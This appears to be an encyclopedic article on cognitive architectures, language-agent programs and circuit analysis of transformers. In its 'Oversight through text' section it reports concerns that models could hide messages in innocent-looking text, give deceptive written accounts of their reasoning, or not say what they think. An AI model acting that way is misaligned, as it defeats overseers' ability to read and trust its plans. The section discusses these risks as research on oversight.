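# Cognitive architecture frameworks for AI systems and mechanistic interpretability

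## What "architecture" means for a mind, a program and a neural network

A cognitive architecture describes what each fixed part of a thinking system does and how information passes between the parts, but not what the system knows. Psychologists and computer scientists developed the idea for the human mind, and since the early 1980s they have written programs that implement particular architectures. Engineers now also use the term for software that connects a large language model (a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text) to memories and tools. Other researchers use it for the organisation that training produces inside the network.

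Evidence about that internal organisation comes mostly from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and causal steps that produce it. Much of this work studies one small computation at a time. Describing a system's architecture involves a broader claim, that the system has named parts with stable roles and stable routes between them. Such a description might organise many small findings, or it might be only a loose comparison with the human mind, put in technical terms. Knowing what "architecture" meant before anyone applied the word to trained networks helps in judging which it is.

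### Fixed structure and the knowledge that runs on it

The idea of a cognitive architecture was modeled on the digital computer. A computer's processor, memory and connecting links stay the same whether it is playing a game or keeping an inventory. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, in a loop called the fetch-execute cycle. The rest of the machine's behavior depends on the stored program. In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) applied this distinction between fixed structure and stored program to people, and defined the cognitive architecture as "the fixed system of mechanisms that underlies and produces cognitive behavior".

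They thought this fixed system explains little behaviour by itself, because what a person does also depends on the person's goal, the task and a large stock of knowledge. If the architecture worked perfectly, they argued, anyone who knew those three things could predict the action without considering the architecture. Its effects show where it falls short, in reaction times, memory errors, slips of the tongue and perceptual illusions. They therefore recommended studying responses too quick for stored strategies to have much effect, and regularities that hold across almost every task, such as the power law of practice. Under this law, the time T that a task takes after N repetitions falls roughly as T = aN⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants.

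Allen Newell, the senior member of the group, had a further reason for wanting whole architectures. Psychologists usually study memory, perception or learning in isolation, but nearly every complete human act uses all of them at once. He compared this approach to playing Twenty Questions with nature, a game he thought nobody could win. Ananthaswamy reports in *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence* that the Princeton researcher Andrew Nam applies the same comparison to the interpretability practice of repeatedly disabling selected network components to see what fails.

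Separating structure from knowledge is useful only if we can tell which of them produces a given regularity. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary box whose output wires carry electrical pulses. When a single and a double pulse occur together, the double pulse comes first, except after one particular longer pattern, when the order reverses. An observer could write a program that reproduces this behaviour and still know very little about the box. The box transmits English in Morse code. The double pulse is the letter i, the single pulse is e, and the longer pattern is c, so the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". It would disappear if the same wiring transmitted German.

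Pylyshyn turned this into a test, which he called cognitive penetrability. If a change in beliefs or information alters a pattern in a way that makes sense given the content of those beliefs or that information, the pattern reflects knowledge, not architecture. In a well-known experiment, the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn had people memorise a map, picture it, and shift their attention from one landmark to another. People took longer when the landmarks were farther apart, and many researchers concluded that mental images have a spatial extent of their own. Pylyshyn used his test to challenge that conclusion. His group showed people a map with lights at the landmarks, where turning on one light turned off the others, and then asked them to imagine the same thing. Distance no longer affected how long they took. On his reading, Kosslyn's subjects had reproduced what they knew about scanning a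 real picture.

The test is better at ruling architecture out than at establishing it, because a pattern that resists change may come from the architecture or from beliefs that no experimenter has yet changed. The test also leaves open how the architecture relates to the physical machine. Pylyshyn's example is an electro-mechanical calculator, whose rounding errors can depend on the size of its storage registers. Two calculators built from quite different parts can have registers of the same size, so the architecture lies at a level of description above the electronics and below the particular program. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, notes that Newell, Pylyshyn and the psychologist John Anderson all offered parallel divisions of this kind.

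### Soar, ACT-R and the Common Model

Soar, which dates from the early 1980s and is still under development, is one of the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a working memory that holds current goals, perceptions and intermediate results, and three long-term memories: procedural memory for skills, semantic memory for facts and episodic memory for past experiences. Skills take the form of production rules, instructions of the form "if this condition holds in working memory, do this". The rules serve to propose, compare and carry out operators, which are possible actions such as stacking a block or recalling a fact. Soar repeats the following cycle:

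1. Input: perceptions and retrieved memories enter working memory.
2. Elaboration: every matching rule of the relevant kinds fires, many of them in parallel. These rules add descriptions of the situation, propose operators and express preferences among them, until nothing further changes.
3. Selection: a fixed procedure weighs the preferences and picks one operator.
4. Application: the rules for that operator change working memory or prepare commands.
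5. Output: the commands go to the motor system and other modules.

When the preferences conflict, or no rule proposes an operator, Soar registers an impasse. It opens a subordinate workspace, called a substate, and runs the same cycle there to work on the missing decision. Soar can plan this way without a planning module. A learning mechanism called chunking can then store the outcome as a new rule, so that Soar can later do in one step what first took many.

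ACT-R, the other long-lived system, focuses more on modelling human behaviour and its links to the brain. Anderson, Byrne, Douglass and colleagues (2004) describe separate modules for perception and movement, for goals and for factual memory, and associate them with distinct regions of the cortex. Each module places its current contents in a small buffer. A production system applies one rule at a time in response to the pattern across the buffers, and numerical processes below the symbolic level influence which rule is selected.

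Rules that look alike function differently in Soar and Act*, a forerunner of ACT-R. Newell and colleagues pointed out that an Act* rule is itself a step in solving the problem, and that rules compete to be the next step. A Soar rule works more like an entry in memory. Its condition is the retrieval cue, its action is the content, and all matching entries are retrieved together. A diagram with a box labelled "production memory" would fit both systems without showing this difference. Soar's structure has also changed, from a single long-term memory for facts and skills in 1989 to three long-term memories in the current version.

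In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom set out what Soar, ACT-R and a third system, Sigma, have in common, and called it a standard model of the mind. A call for papers from AAAI (2018), an American society for AI research, already used its present name, the Common Model of Cognition. The model has a working memory at the centre, procedural and declarative (factual) long-term memories, modules for perception and action, and a repeated cycle in which procedural memory responds to the contents of working memory and changes them. It is an abstract specification, and no one runs it as a program.

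Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, questioned the standard of evidence for convergence between architectures. The objection has some force, because Soar and ACT-R both descend from earlier production systems and their designers knew each other's work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independently developed architectures would be. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) disputes the analogy with the Standard Model of particle physics, because a model of the mind has no obvious symmetry laws to make it predictive and researchers share no convention about how large its elements should be. In 2025 the Soar group published a proposal to add metacognition, which is reasoning about one's own reasoning, to the standard model of the mind.

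### A production system worked by hand

A production system small enough to run on paper makes the division between architecture and knowledge concrete. Let the task be 47 + 38. The architecture consists of a working memory, a long-term memory and a loop that, on each cycle, finds the rule whose condition matches working memory and carries it out. The knowledge consists of a table of addition facts and three rules. (The *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* represents such a fact as a small record with slots for two addends, three and four, and a sum, seven.) The rules are these:

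- ADD: if the current column has two digits and no sum yet, look up the total of the digits and the carry, store it as the sum, and set the carry to 0.
- CARRY: if the sum is 10 or more, take 10 from it and set the carry to 1.
- WRITE: if the sum is 9 or less, write it in the answer, clear the sum, and move one column to the left.

Working memory then goes through these states:

| Cycle | Rule that fires | Column | Digits | Sum | Carry | Answer |
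|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | units | 7, 8 | none | 0 | blank |
| 1 | ADD | units | 7, 8 | 15 | 0 | blank |
| 2 | CARRY | units | 7, 8 | 5 | 1 | blank |
| 3 | WRITE | tens | 4, 3 | none | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | ADD | tens | 4, 3 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | WRITE | hundreds | none | none | 0 | 85 |

On the sixth cycle no condition matches, so the loop stops. The rules don't specify the order in which they fire. CARRY fires in the units column because the sum there is 15, but not in the tens column, where the sum is 8. Newell and colleagues call this a recognise-act cycle, in contrast to the fetch-execute cycle of an ordinary computer, which follows a pointer through a list of instructions and needs explicit tests and branches to depart from the listed order.

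The same three rules fail on 57 + 68. The system writes 25, moves to the hundreds column and stops because there are no digits there, leaving a carry of 1 in working memory. Soar would register an impasse at this point. A fourth rule, for a column with a carry and no digits, would fix this. Adding it would change the system's knowledge but not its memories or loop.

Published models of arithmetic follow the same pattern with more rules. The models in *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) set up a subgoal for each column. The agent in Soar's *Arithmetic* adds and subtracts using tables of simple facts, without built-in mathematical functions. Goldwater, in *Cognitive Modeling*, describes a model of children's subtraction by Young and O'Shea, who deleted rules from a set that works correctly. The reduced sets accounted for a large percentage of the errors that children make. On that account, a child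 who makes one of these errors has the same architecture as a child who subtracts correctly, but lacks a rule.

### The parts of a transformer

Today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Engineers specify how many components a transformer has and how they connect, but they don't write in rules like ADD or CARRY. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each component computes.

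A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a moderately sized model, each vector has a few thousand entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them using the preceding text. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks a token based on these scores, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

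Between input and output, each token position has one running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it through two kinds of component.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head uses the stream to compute a query vector q for the current position, and a key vector k and a value vector v for that position and each earlier one. The weight that position i gives to position j is softmax(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of entries in each key vector and softmax turns a set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, transforms the result and adds it to the stream at position i. For instance, a head that linked pronouns to their nouns might give a high weight to the noun's position whenever the current token is a pronoun. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, has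 32 layers with 32 heads each, 1,024 in all, as Ananthaswamy notes.

Feed-forward blocks, or MLP blocks (for "multilayer perceptron"), work on one position at a time. In its simplest form, such a block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the stream. If xᵢ is the stream at position i when it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps, a common form of the layer computes

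uᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ headₕ(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = uᵢ + MLP(uᵢ)

and passes xᵢ′ to the next layer.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular text. They change with the text, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A vector of activations is a point in a high-dimensional space, so researchers often describe its contents in terms of directions. A feature is a direction that represents one property of the input or the computation, and a circuit is a set of connected features or components that carries out a particular computation.

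This layout could be compared with Soar by treating the residual stream as a working memory, a layer as a decision cycle and the MLP blocks as a store of rules. The equations hold for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training, so they neither support nor rule out these comparisons.

### Four objects with one name

A description of an AI system's architecture may concern any of four things. One is the engineering layout, expressed by the equations above, which specifies the number of layers and heads and how they are connected. Designers choose this layout before training, and anyone with the model's specification can check it, but it does not show what the trained parts do. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that inspecting a model's architecture, learning objective or parameters will not show how it achieves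 its performance or which capacities we can meaningfully ascribe to it.

An agent architecture is a program that people write around a model. Ordinary code calls the model, saves some of its output, gives it access to tools and determines when to call it again. CoALA is a framework for describing such programs, and its terms for memories and decision cycles come from systems like Soar. Reading the code shows what the parts are and how they connect, but not how well the model uses them.

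An internal architecture is the functional organisation that training has produced in the network's weights and activations. The original separation of structure from knowledge is harder to draw here than in a computer, where the processor is separate from the memory that holds the program. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that the connection weights are the only form of memory in a neural network. A transformer can also use the text in its context, but its weights hold both what it has learned about the world and any stable organisation it has, so a researcher has to distinguish the two by what they do.

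Fodor and Pylyshyn also explained why a system's cognitive architecture cannot be inferred from its engineering layout. They defined a cognitive architecture as the basic operations and resources that act on a system's representations, the sort of thing a "user's manual" would list. Their opponents agreed that a network of simple units can implement a classical machine that stores and manipulates symbols. A neural network could therefore contain rules or a working memory, but anyone who claims that a particular network does still has to find them in it.

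People also use "architecture" for lists of abilities to be scored. An evaluator writes tests for human faculties such as memory, attention and reasoning, then reports a profile of the results. The profile can look like an architecture diagram when drawn as boxes, but the boxes represent test scores and have no connections between them.

An example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose a user tells an assistant on Monday that her dog is called Biscuit, and on Friday, in a new conversation, the assistant uses the name. Does the system have long-term memory for past conversations?

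The answer is yes for the agent architecture if the program saved a note on Monday and inserted it into the text that the model received on Friday. The answer is no for the engineering layout, because the transformer has no component that carries anything over between conversations. Its weights were the same on both days, and Monday's activations are gone. An evaluator who scores abilities would record a success, and would do the same if the developers had retrained the weights on Monday's conversation instead of saving a note.

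The episode establishes very little about the internal architecture. Some attention heads presumably carried the name from the inserted note to the position where the model produced it. They might belong to a general store that many other processes use, or they might perform a few copying steps with no wider role. The correct answer on Friday is compatible with both. To find out, a researcher would have to deliberately change the network's activations (an intervention) and see what else depends on those heads. Deleting the saved note would remove the agent's memory and make it fail the recall test, but it would leave the network's internal organisation unchanged. Conversely, a network could contain a limited shared store, of the kind that global workspace theory proposes for the human brain, even if nobody included one in the layout or the code.

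## Agent programs built around a language model

The assistant that remembered a dog's name is one of many programs that engineers have built around a language model. At first, most projects used their own terms for the parts. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed a shared vocabulary in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. Their framework, CoALA, keeps Soar's general plan but replaces most of the hand-written rules with a language model.

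### Memories, actions and the decision cycle

Because the model keeps nothing between calls, the program has to store whatever the agent will need later. CoALA divides this material into working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory, the same four kinds as in Soar. An agent's episodic memory might hold past conversations or games, and its semantic memory holds facts about the world and the agent itself. Its procedural memory, or know-how, is partly in the program's code and partly in the model's weights.

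Working memory in CoALA is a data structure in the program, separate from the model's context window, and it persists across calls to the model. For each call, the program writes some of the contents of working memory into a prompt, then parses the model's output and saves the result back to working memory.

An agent's episodic and semantic memory can start out empty, but a designer must supply some procedural memory before the agent can run. Sumers and colleagues consider writing to procedural memory much riskier than writing to the other two, because an agent that edits its own code can easily introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions.

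The agent's actions are either external or internal. External actions, which CoALA calls grounding, affect something outside the agent, for example by moving a robot, answering a person or operating a website. There are three kinds of internal action. Retrieval copies information from long-term memory into working memory. In reasoning, the model processes the contents of working memory and writes the result back there. Learning writes to long-term memory, so saving a note and retraining the model's weights both count.

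Each decision cycle has a planning stage and an execution stage. In planning, the program uses retrieval and reasoning to propose one or more actions, may give each a value, and selects one. It then executes that action, which must be external or a learning action, takes in any new observation and starts again. Many agents use only some of these steps. ReAct, a widely copied design from 2022, takes one reasoning step and then acts, without comparing alternatives. SayCan, a kitchen robot, had no reasoning step and chose among 551 fixed skills by combining the model's scores with a learned estimate of whether each skill would work. Tree of Thoughts proposes, evaluates and searches through many lines of reasoning, and its only external action is to submit an answer.

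The boundary between an agent and its environment is partly a matter of convention. Sumers and colleagues suggest drawing it according to who controls the resource in question. The public Wikipedia is part of the environment because other people can change it, while an offline copy that only the agent can edit may count as part of the agent's memory.

### One request through the cycle

Sumers and colleagues sketch a shopping assistant, and the example below fills in their sketch with invented details. A customer writes, "I need a new bulb for the lamp I bought from you." The agent may write to episodic memory but can only read semantic and procedural memory, so those two stay the same throughout. Semantic memory lists two lamps, the Arlo (small fitting) and the Brio (large fitting), and two bulbs, A (small, £4) and B (large, £3). Procedural memory consists of the model's weights, the search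 functions, the prompt templates and the loop itself. The other two stores change as follows:

| Step | Working memory afterwards | Episodic memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The request | March: bought an Arlo lamp |
| 1. Retrieve from episodic memory | Adds the March purchase | No change |
| 2. Retrieve from semantic memory | Adds the Arlo's fitting and both bulbs | No change |
| 3. Propose, by reasoning | Adds two options: offer A, offer B | No change |
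| 4. Evaluate, by reasoning | Adds scores: A 9, B 2 | No change |
| 5. Select, by code | Adds the choice: offer A | No change |
| 6. Execute an external action | Adds the reply sent and the customer's answer, "Ordered, thanks" | No change |
| 7. Plan the next cycle, by reasoning | Adds a one-line summary of the sale | No change |
| 8. Execute a learning action | No change | March: bought an Arlo lamp. June: bought bulb A for it |

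Steps 1 to 6 are one decision cycle, and steps 7 and 8 are another. The model runs only in steps 3, 4 and 7, and code runs the other steps.

The code guarantees that the March purchase is in the prompt when the model scores the two bulbs, but not that the purchase affects the scores. If most desk lamps take small bulbs, the model might recommend bulb A even without the record. One test is to change "Arlo" to "Brio" in the March record, run the request again and see whether the agent switches to bulb B.

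### The model as a probabilistic production system

CoALA gives a reason for reusing the old architectures beyond the convenience of their vocabulary. In their original form, production systems rewrite strings. A rule XYZ → XWZ allows Y to become W wherever it stands between X and Z. Sumers and colleagues describe a call to a language model in the same notation. If X is the prompt and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are possible continuations, each call applies one of the productions

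X → X Yᵢ

with probability P(Yᵢ | X). The model produces a continuation token by token, so if Y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ,

P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) · P(y₂ | X, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | X, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Given the prompt "47 + 38 =", for example, a model might assign a probability of 0.98 to "85" and 0.01 to "75".

Prompting methods then become sequences of productions. In self-critique, the model answers a question, criticises the answer and answers again, so the string grows from Q to QA, QAC and then QACA. Adding examples or search results to a prompt is also a production, and makes good continuations more likely at the next step. Production systems needed memories and a decision cycle before they could serve as agents, and Sumers and colleagues infer that the same controls might suit language models.

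The comparison works for whole calls but doesn't explain how the network produces its output. Any program that assigns probabilities to continuations fits the notation, including a simple table of word frequencies. The condition of each production is also the entire prompt. In the pen-and-paper addition system, a reader could inspect the CARRY rule, delete it and predict which sums would go wrong. X → X Y contains no comparable rule to delete, because it only restates what the model did. Sumers and colleagues call this opacity the main disadvantage of language models compared with traditional production systems. Whether a transformer's weights can implement separate rules depends on its internal architecture.

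### What the code guarantees

The difficulty in the shopping example applies to agent architectures in general:

1. The parts of an agent program are data structures and functions that people wrote.
2. Anyone who reads the code can therefore check which stores exist and what passes between them. A description that matches the code is true by construction.
3. Most of these parts influence behaviour only by changing the text that the model receives.
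4. The code determines what that text contains, but not how the model responds to it.
5. A store can therefore supply text on every cycle and make no difference to what the agent does. The model may also do work, such as planning, for which the program has no part.

Some parts of an agent program act through code alone, so a diagram of the program can show what they do. For example, a check that blocks impossible actions works however the model responds. Other parts reach the model as text, and the diagram doesn't show what effect that text has. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) similarly distinguishes specifying an agent's components from measuring whether the agent uses them coherently.

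Even the boundaries between stores are weaker than in Soar. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that Soar kept its types of memory apart by design, whereas a language agent's skills, facts and records of events are often the same kind of text with different tags. Code can make a store read-only, but that does not stop an entry from working as another type of memory once it is in the prompt. Suppose the shopping customer had added, "Always show me the cheapest option." The summary of the sale would put that sentence in episodic memory, and on the next visit the agent could treat it as a rule.

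### Removing and replacing parts

Some work since 2023 has extended the comparison with older architectures. One approach is to list the design patterns that recur in pre-transformer systems and treat any missing from today's agents as likely gaps. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues that designs borrowed this way are easier to interpret than arbitrary ones, and that letting models invent their own would waste what researchers already know about which methods suit which problems. Other studies test an agent's parts by removing one and measuring the agent's performance again.

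*RecMem* (2026) tested an agent with three memories by disabling each one separately. With all three, the agent scored 81.10, as judged by another language model. The score dropped to 79.94 without episodic memory, 70.58 without semantic memory and 51.88 without the "subconscious" store. These differences mostly reflect where the information was stored, rather than the three mental faculties that the names suggest. Only the subconscious store holds material that has not recurred enough for the program to consolidate, so disabling that store removed much of the evidence that the questions required. The semantic store keeps details that the episodic summaries leave out, and could largely make up for their loss.

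Removing one part at a time can miss how parts interact. *RPMS* (2026) therefore compared four versions of an agent on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The versions had retrieved rules, memories of earlier attempts, both or neither, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. With Llama 3.1 8B, a plain ReAct agent completed 48 of 134 tasks and the full system completed 80, a gain of 23.9 percentage points. Adding only the rules gained 14.9 points. The full system's gain fell to 15.7 points with the 70B version of Llama and 11.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weak evidence that stronger models need the parts less, because Sonnet reached 98.5% and had little room left to improve.

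Removing components from an agent is more informative when different removals cause different failures. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) came close to showing this on ALFWorld, using one memory for how successful attempts move through the stages of a task and another for which actions are possible. The full agent succeeded on 94.8% of tasks. Without the progress memory, it succeeded on 90.3%, and 13.0% of its actions were invalid. Without the feasibility memory, it succeeded on 85.8%, and 26.3% of its actions were invalid. The effects overlapped, however, since removing either memory lengthened the average attempt from 14.6 steps to just over 20. The feasibility memory was also executable code by default, so its effect did not depend only on how the model responded to text.

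Recent models still benefit from added memory components. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) reports lower scores for GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Astra after removing stored images, an associative index, procedures the agent had written, or memory consolidation. It is harder to tell which component matters most. On two long tasks, GPT-6-Astra scored 9.3 ± 0.6 with a plain chronological log instead of the index and 9.0 ± 0.6 without consolidation, a difference smaller than either margin.

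How much a part appears to contribute also depends on what else is in the program. *BrainMem* (2026) added working, episodic and semantic memory to a GPT-4o agent one after another, and success rose from 64.0% to 76.0%. Adding them in a different order might have changed how much of that 12-point gain was credited to each. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states that an ablation result holds only for the configuration from which the part was removed. It recommends testing a memory under at least three conditions. For instance, a distilled lesson might outperform an empty prompt but not the raw record it came from.

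### When the content of a memory makes no difference

Removing a store shows that its presence matters, but not that the agent uses its contents. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the stores but altered their contents. Their agents had raw records of past attempts, short lessons that a model had distilled from such attempts, or both. The researchers shuffled the steps in the raw records or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They corrupted the lessons or replaced them with irrelevant remarks, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion", or with strings of symbols.

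The raw records affected the success of an ALFWorld agent team much more than the lessons did. When the team ran on Qwen3-235B, replacing the records people had chosen with irrelevant ones cut its success rate from 78.4% to 47.8%. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in records the agents had collected themselves cut the rate from 75.4% to 47.0%. When symbols replaced the lessons, the Qwen3 team still succeeded 77.6% of the time.

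An ordinary ablation can mislead, as it does for ReasoningBank, an agent that stores only distilled lessons. Deleting the lessons lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks, which by itself would suggest that the agent had learned from experience. But corrupted, irrelevant or meaningless lessons worked almost as well as the real ones, and sometimes slightly better. Gemini 3 Pro showed the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gain may come from something superficial, such as having a block of text in that position.

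The lessons could help in some tasks and harm in others while leaving the average unchanged. Zhao and colleagues examined cases where the agent succeeded without the lessons and failed with them. In one, the agent had to report the refund on a cancelled order. It cited a stored tip against opening an order's details when the total was already visible, skipped that page and failed. Without the tip, it opened the page and succeeded. The lessons can therefore affect a decision, though the average is little evidence that their content helps.

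The authors give three causes: many lessons are too vague, models rely more on the text of the current task than on retrieved material, and some tasks need no memory. On a set of multi-step factual questions, an agent using Qwen3-32B scored 62 with its memory intact and between 63 and 65 in every condition where the memory was spoiled. These findings seem to conflict with *AgentSpec* (2026), which swapped modules under a common protocol and found that memory helped only when it was concise and structured. The two may be compatible, since a concise record of a task's state can be far more specific than a general lesson. *AgentSpec* also compared whole modules, so a gain from a memory module does not necessarily show that the agent used the module's content.

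### Planning without a planner

A component's label can also suggest that its function exists only there. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) set out to test all 32 combinations of five agent components. One of them, planning, is an instruction to break the task into subgoals. The model may still plan without that instruction.

Evidence that models do this is still indirect. A model trained inside one coding program often does worse inside another, even when both programs run the same basic loop. *DCAS* (2026) attributes much of the gap to planning habits that the model absorbed from the first program. As evidence, it reports that two such models improved in both Claude Code and OpenCode when they wrote a plan before starting, but writing a plan might help any agent, whatever its training.

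*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three agent programs on the same questions, with three attempts at each. One program was ReAct, one wrote a plan and then executed it, and one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model in the test gained the most from the structured programs, contrary to Starace's preregistered prediction that stronger models would need a separate planner less. The three-role program beat ReAct on those questions for Anthropic's models, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview or GPT-5.5. Starace had also expected the plan-first program to do better on tasks that involve reading files, but it did not.

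In 2023, Sumers and colleagues imagined a future model that lists and evaluates its options in its own context and keeps its whole memory there, and then one that does all this "implicitly in neurons", without writing anything. They thought CoALA might still help researchers look for the corresponding circuits. Long contexts have not made separate memories redundant so far. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), replacing an active memory with only a long context reduced task completion in the MemoryArena benchmark from over 80% to roughly 45%.

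### Oversight through text

Because these agents pass so much of their work through text, some researchers expect them to be easier to supervise. Seth Herd made this case in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, an essay written when AutoGPT and similar programs were new. People give such an agent its main goals in ordinary language, and it does much of its planning in the same language, so an overseer can read its plans. The program can also compare the plans with the agent's goals and call for a human when a plan might breach its ethical goals or remove it from human control. Herd added that developers would build these agents anyway, so this kind of safety would require little extra from them.

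Herd cautioned that models might learn to hide messages in innocent-looking text, that capable agents would write far more than anyone could read, and that the text could become a deceptive account of the processing that produced it.

If a shopping assistant can reach the outside world only through the program built around its language model, it cannot place an order or change its memory without calling a function. The program can log that call, check it or hold it for approval, whether or not the model's stated reasons are accurate. Reading those reasons explains the agent's decision only if the text reflects what actually produced it.

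ReAct prompts include worked examples with written thoughts between the actions. In an early test, described in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) replaced those thoughts with a stock phrase unrelated to the task. GPT-4's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 23.3% to 36.6%, two versions of GPT-3.5 changed by less than four percentage points, and Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 30%. Verma and colleagues concluded that the content of the thoughts has minimal influence, which is hard to reconcile with the Claude Opus result. They also changed the thoughts in the examples, not those the agents wrote while working, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about whether an agent's own reasoning accurately explains its actions.

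Later studies have asked that question of models trained to reason at length. Chen, Benton and colleagues answered it in the title of a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The work of Zhao and colleagues raises a similar problem for whole agents. The scrambled versions show that it would usually be a mistake to credit ReasoningBank's lessons with the agent's success, though a reader would naturally do so after seeing a log of the program retrieving relevant lessons and giving them to the model. In the refund task, by contrast, the agent's stated reason seems to have been the real one, since it made the error when it had the tip and avoided it when it did not. An overseer could not tell from the two logs alone which to believe.

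An overseer who doubts an agent's stated reason for an action can test it by editing the relevant text and running the agent again. This works for anything the agent read or wrote, but not for steps the model computes without writing them down. Researchers have found some of these steps with the J-lens, a method for reading a network's activations. To test whether such a step influenced the action, a researcher has to intervene inside the network.

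## Circuit analysis of a trained network

The obvious targets for an intervention inside a network are the attention heads and the neurons, the individual numbers that an MLP block computes between its two matrices. For years, most researchers thought single neurons were the wrong components to study.

### Features and superposition

The usual reason, given by Anthropic (2023), is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in Inception v1, an early image model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

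The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that needs more features than it has neurons represents each feature as a direction across several neurons, and these directions overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. In a simplified version of the example, the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72° apart, with "apple" between "dog" and "heart". The dot product of the activations with a concept's direction measures how strongly that concept is present. If only "dog" is active, at strength 1, the reading for "dog" is 1 and the reading for "apple" is cos 72°, or about 0.31, which a threshold could remove. If "dog" and "heart" are both active at strength 1, the reading for "apple" is about 0.62, while the readings for "dog" and "heart" are each only 1 + cos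 144°, or about 0.19, so the network would wrongly detect "apple" instead of the other two.

Superposition, in which a network represents features as overlapping directions, works best when few features are active at once. If a network relies on it, researchers have to recover those directions before studying how they interact. The usual method is to train a second network to reproduce the first one's activations using a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Those units are the proposed features. A circuit can be built from these features or from larger components, such as whole attention heads.

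### The indirect-object circuit

Circuit analysis starts with a behaviour that is easy to score. The researcher looks for components that might produce it, then ablates them or patches them (replaces some of their activations with those from a different input). The researcher also checks whether the proposed circuit can produce the behaviour alone.

The standard historical example concerns GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Over 100,000 generated sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name, which outscored the other name 99.3%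 of the time. The logit difference compares only the two names, and because such sentences can continue in other ways, the model gave the correct name an average probability of 49%.

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues ran the model on each sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. They then reran the original, but replaced what one head passed to one destination with what it had passed in the copy. A large drop in the logit difference meant that this route carried information the task needed. Working backwards from the output, they found three main stages:

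- Three "name mover" heads in the later layers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. They copy almost any name they attend to, scoring above 95% on a test where the average head scores below 20%.
- Four "S-inhibition" heads in earlier layers steer the name movers away from "John", the subject of the sentence. Without their signal, the name movers attend more to the first "John".
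- Several heads at the second "John" detect that the name has already occurred. They pass on the position of the first "John" more than the name itself. Changing the position in their output caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name at the same position caused less than 8%.

Together these heads carry out a short algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

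Ablating a head by setting its output to zero may disrupt later layers that depend on its usual value, so Wang and colleagues replaced the output with its average over sentences of the same form with random names. This average keeps the information that a name appears in a given position, but not which name it is. When they ablated all three name movers this way, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A small effect from ablation therefore does not show that a component was unused in the intact network.

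Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference when everything outside a given set of components is ablated. C \ K is the circuit without the components in K.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit performs about as well as the whole model.
- Completeness: for every subset K of C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small, so the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage.
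- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score substantially.

Suppose a model has two identical paths, A and B, and scores 3 if either is working. A circuit containing only A is faithful, because it also scores 3. It is incomplete, because removing A leaves the model's score at 3 but lowers the circuit's score to 0. A circuit with both paths is complete, and it is also minimal, because removing either path lowers the score once the other has been removed.

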